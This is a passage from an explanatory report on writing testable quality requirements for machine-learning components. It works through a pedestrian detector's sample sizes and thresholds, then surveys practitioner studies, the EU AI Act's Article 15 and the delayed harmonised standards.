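Rabanser and colleagues let practitioners give consistency less weight, or leave it out, for creative tools, which need variety. Consistency and variety conflict by definition only if consistency requires identical outputs. If it requires only that outputs follow the same rules, a tool can offer both.

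For tasks with right and wrong answers, part of the conflict follows from arithmetic. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds is 2p − p², and the chance that both succeed is p². These add up to 2p. Faghih and colleagues point out that if two models have the same average success, the one that scores higher on one measure must therefore score lower on the other by the same amount.

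One model can be more likely than another to succeed on every one of several attempts, but less likely to succeed at least once. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average success on a test of general knowledge. The older model was 10 percentage points more likely to answer all five wordings of a question correctly, but 9.3 points less likely to answer at least one correctly. Which model is better depends on whether every attempt has to succeed or only one. A model with a higher average success rate could outperform both of them on both measures.

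Consistency between versions has a similar limit. If an old model is wrong on 10% of cases and its replacement on 4%, their answers must differ on at least 6% of cases. Negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, have no such minimum, because the new model could correct the old one's mistakes without making new ones.

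## Writing requirements that can be tested

The four properties don't reliably improve together, so a specification needs a separate requirement for each. These requirements often start out too vague to test. Given "the detector shall be robust", for example, engineers could disagree about what the detector has to withstand and how well it has to perform. To make the requirement testable, they have to choose a condition, a measure, a threshold, a sample size and a consequence for failing.

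### From a wish to a pass mark

Suppose a carmaker wants its pedestrian detector to be robust to fog. Its engineers could define the condition as fog with a visibility of 50 to 100 metres, which they can check with an instrument. They could then measure the share of pedestrians within 40 metres that the detector finds. They might require the detector to find at least 85% of pedestrians in fog and to lose less than 10 percentage points compared with clear weather. If it fails either requirement, the car can't offer automated driving in fog.

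The sample has to be large enough to tell a good detector from a lucky one. Let p₀ be the true share of pedestrians that the detector finds in clear weather and p₁ the true share in fog, so its true loss L is p₀ − p₁. Let M be the limit on the loss, here 10 points. If the tester uses different pedestrians in each condition, the number needed in each is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / (M − L)².

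The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a detector whose true loss is M to 5%. The 1.282 gives a detector whose true loss is L a 90% chance of passing. Detector B in the earlier fog example finds 95% of pedestrians in clear weather and 90% in fog, so

n = 8.57 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05², or 472 pedestrians in each condition.

A detector that found 87% in fog would need about 3,440 in each condition for the same chance of passing, because its loss of 8 points is much closer to the limit. A developer who can't run such a large test has to build a detector that beats the limit by a wide margin, or negotiate a looser limit before testing starts.

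Photographing the same pedestrians in both conditions can make the test smaller. If the people detector B misses in fog include everyone it misses in clear weather, 163 pairs of photographs are enough. If it misses entirely different people in the two conditions, the tester needs 506 pairs.

These figures assume independent results, but pedestrians from the same foggy morning share the same light and dirt on the lens. If each trip supplies ten pedestrians and results within a trip have a correlation of 0.1, the tester has to multiply the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The test then needs about 900 pedestrians in each condition, from 90 trips.

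The table gives one requirement for each property. The thresholds are invented, and each test is large enough to support its threshold with 95% confidence.

| Property | Condition | Measure and threshold | Test | If the detector fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Everyday driving without fog, on the mix of roads that customers use | Reports a pedestrian too late in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 encounters with one version and no late report | The carmaker does not release that version |
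| Robustness | Fog with a visibility of 50 to 100 metres | Finds at least 85% of pedestrians and loses less than 10 points | 472 pedestrians in fog and 472 in clear weather | The car does not offer automated driving in fog |
| Consistency | A new version replaces the current one | Misses fewer than 1% of the pedestrians that the current version finds | At most 12 misses among 2,000 such pedestrians | The current version stays in use |
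| Flexibility | A new region where the detector finds fewer than 90% of pedestrians | Finds at least 90% within ten working days, after training on 500 new images | At least 553 found out of 600 new pedestrians | The car does not offer automated driving in that region |

A program that reported a pedestrian in every image would pass all four tests, so the specification also needs a limit on false alarms, such as less than one needless braking per 10,000 km. The carmaker could demonstrate this by driving 30,000 km without a needless braking. The flexibility requirement also needs a limit on forgetting, like the one in the earlier change control plan for eye-disease software.

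A requirement needs more than a precise threshold to be testable. Habibullah's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems*, gives the example of a lane identification model that must be 99.99% accurate. A developer could meet this requirement by testing only on empty motorways in sunshine, though even there they would need about 30,000 images without a single error to support the claim. Another of Habibullah's examples requires a function to detect objects within a thousandth of a second in the conditions for which the car is designed. This requirement specifies the conditions, but two testers could still disagree about whether the limit applies to the average detection time or to every detection.

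### From the car to the detector

The meaning of "too late" in the reliability requirement depends on the car. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h has to stop for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 19 metres to stop, which leaves 21 metres before it must start braking. It covers those in 1.5 seconds. If the rest of the car takes half a second to apply the brakes, the detector has one second to report the pedestrian.

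The carmaker also has to divide the permitted failures among the car's components. If it tolerates failure in 1 encounter in 500, it could allow the detector 1 in 1,000 and leave the other 1 in 1,000 for the cameras, planning software and brakes combined. The chance that at least one component fails is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so the total stays within 1 in 500 even if the failures are not independent.

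Lewis and colleagues, who work mainly at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, sorted qualities by where a developer can test them. A developer can test some qualities, such as the detector's response time, on the component itself. Other qualities belong to the whole system but place demands on the component. For example, testing the detector alone can't show whether it will slow down the car's other software when they share a computer. But the system's engineers can set limits on the detector's memory and computing time, and its developer can test whether it stays within them. A few qualities make sense only for the whole system.

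The SEI team judged that 65 of its 80 groups of qualities impose requirements on the component, and that 40 of those 65 can also be tested at the component level. Component developers therefore have to get most of the information they need from the system's designers. In many organisations, the developers and designers work in separate teams or companies, and the developers never see the system's requirements.

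Developers also have to use test results to revisit the requirements for the whole system. If the detector can't report pedestrians within one second, the carmaker could limit the car to 40 km/h, which would give the detector two seconds.

Lewis and colleagues built their list of qualities into Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE), an open-source process and software tool. The developer and the system's owners go through the list to agree on what the system needs from the component. The developer then looks for suitable tests in a catalogue of example code. The catalogue has at least one example for each quality, and organisations can add their own, so a team that wrote a fog test for one detector could reuse it for the next. MLTE can't determine how many pedestrians a detector may miss. The SEI team has not yet done its planned study of how people use the tool.

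Carmakers find this handover difficult. Habibullah's thesis includes group interviews with 19 people from five automotive companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. Seventeen discussed breaking requirements down and described a gap between the requirements for the car and what they could specify for a learned component. Many relied instead on descriptions of driving scenarios and the conditions in which the car is meant to operate.

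The interviewees also struggled to specify data and labels, which carmakers often buy from suppliers. They complained of inconsistent labelling and missing guidelines, which can affect whether a detector passes its test. If 3% of the people in a test set are half hidden behind buses and the guidelines don't specify whether to count them, the measured detection rate could move by up to 3 points depending on who labelled the images.

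### What practitioners do

The 22 practitioners who completed the SEI survey in August and September 2025 rated reliability and robustness among the five most important qualities to test. They rated resilience the second hardest to test, after resistance to malicious use. But when asked what they test or should test, they mostly named accuracy. Those answers cover both what they do and what they think they should do, so robustness may be tested even less often than the answers suggest.

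The respondents rated retrainability among the five easiest qualities to test, probably because a developer can check in an afternoon whether retraining works at all. Measuring how much performance it restores takes much longer. They rated domain adaptability, the quality closest to flexibility, among the five least important. These rankings are only a rough guide, because the survey was small and by invitation only, and 12 of the 22 respondents had at most read about quality attributes.

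Habibullah and colleagues had found similar gaps in knowledge when they interviewed ten practitioners in the winter of 2020–21 about quality requirements for machine learning. Some did not recognise the term "non-functional requirement" until they saw a list of examples. According to Habibullah's thesis, interviewees considered robustness difficult to measure because it was not quantifiable. Researchers have many ways to quantify it, so the harder problem is probably deciding which changes the system must withstand and how much performance it can acceptably lose.

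Interviewees also said that rigorous testing was expensive and that customers had no expectations about such qualities. In a follow-up survey with 30 usable responses, 20 of the 26 people who answered the question agreed that customers' lack of awareness was a challenge, and 16 agreed that engineers' lack of awareness was. When asked where they define quality requirements, 72% chose the whole system, 17% the model and 11% the data. If a requirement is defined only for the whole car, the detector's developer has nothing to test. These responses date from 2021 and 2022, before most companies used large language models, and practice may have changed.

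Habibullah designed a framework with five steps to address these problems. For the pedestrian detector, they might look like this:

1. Choose the important qualities and rank them. The carmaker might put reliability above flexibility.
2. Define each quality for this product and decide which parts it applies to. "Robustness" might mean robustness to fog and glare, and apply to the detector and cameras.
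3. Settle conflicts between qualities. A detector that reports more doubtful shapes misses fewer people but causes more needless braking.
4. Choose a measure for each quality, such as the loss of detection rate in fog.
5. Write each specific requirement in a standard template.

Teams can move back and forth between the steps, which helps if a team discovers only in the fourth step that it lacks the resources to test what it defined in the second.

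The evidence for the framework is thin. Habibullah evaluated it in four interviews with five practitioners, who saw potential in it and suggested changes. Habibullah did not compare requirements written with and without it. Bajraktari, Krause and Kücherer, in *Documentation of Non-Functional Requirements for Systems with Machine Learning Components*, went a little further by trying a template on real projects at two IT companies, and reported that the requirements became more complete. But a complete template can still contain an untestable requirement, such as "high" for robustness.

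### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these qualities in "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of certain products, as well as systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment. *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup systems. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the maker measured it.

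Article 15 seems to require consistency in the level of performance, not agreement between outputs. A new version of a detector that was as accurate as the old one but failed on different people could satisfy that wording and still fail the consistency requirement in the table above. The article also does not require a system to regain lost performance by adjusting.

Article 15 does regulate one risk of adjustment. If a system keeps learning in use, its maker must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. The parcel inspection system described earlier has this problem, because inspectors open only the parcels it flags. A testable version of the duty could require inspectors to open 300 randomly chosen unflagged parcels every week. If they find nothing illegal, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged parcels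 contain anything illegal. If they do find anything illegal, the system would have to stop learning until its developers have investigated.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission can limit some of the requirements, including those in Article 15, for products where other EU laws offer equal protection.

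A system already on the market when the rules take effect will generally have to comply only if its maker significantly changes its design. Makers who regularly retrain their models will therefore want to know whether retraining counts as such a change.

Article 15 will not apply directly to the pedestrian detector, because the EU regulates car safety under separate laws. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same category, although the Commission has to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

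### Standards that do not exist yet

The Act relies on technical standards to specify what "appropriate" means. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and if a maker follows one, the authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. These standards are late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems.

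The robustness standard is at an early stage. In May 2025, *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, described a single document on accuracy and robustness. DIN now lists the two as separate projects that both began on 4 August 2026, 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply. By contrast, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft on how systems should log events, was ready for comment in May.

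To save time, CEN and CENELEC have decided that AI standards can skip the final vote if the consultation before it has a positive result (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They will deal with any comments in the next version, so a maker could spend months meeting a threshold or test method that is already due for revision.

Another concern is who writes the standards. According to the European Ombudsman, one complainant had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of a working group. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. Openness matters more if a standard contains thresholds, because a company with an expert on the committee could push for thresholds that its own product already meets.

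In the meantime, international standards offer methods. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its second part covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, the mathematical proofs described earlier, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. That scope doesn't include how large a change a product must withstand, although whether the product passes can depend on this choice.

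ISO/IEC TS 25058 gives general guidance on evaluating the quality of AI systems. For accuracy, appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* recommends ISO/IEC TS 4213, which describes measures for classification systems. These documents can help an engineer choose a measure and a method, but the maker still has to justify the threshold.

### Who should set the thresholds?

Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. Under Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory text, the appropriate level depends on a system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This is sensible because the acceptable error rate varies with the use, and technology changes faster than law. A 5% error rate might be acceptable in software that sorts holiday photographs but not in software that identifies suspects. Cars became so much better at avoiding pedestrians at night between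 2019 and 2025 that a threshold based on the 2019 cars would now be very easy to meet.

Fixed tests can also encourage makers to design narrowly for the test, which may be why the highly rated Honda did not slow for reflective strips. A maker that only has to pass a fixed test has little reason to look for such cases, but it might do so if it had to analyse its own product's risks.

However, a maker that chooses its own threshold can choose one that its product already meets. It can manipulate the test conditions just as easily. Two carmakers could both state that their detectors find 90% of pedestrians in fog, even if one tested at 50 metres' visibility and the other at 200. A buyer could not compare the detectors, and an inspector who suspected that one was unsafe would have no agreed figure to cite. The "state of the art" is also hard to establish if every maker measures something different.

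Standardising test conditions and methods is therefore easier to justify than setting one threshold for all products. A standard for pedestrian detectors could define fog, set the level of confidence and require a minimum number of independent trips. Regulators for each kind of product could then set thresholds and raise them as technology improves. To discourage makers from designing for the test, the standard could list a wide range of clothing, lighting and weather, and testers could draw combinations at random on the day.
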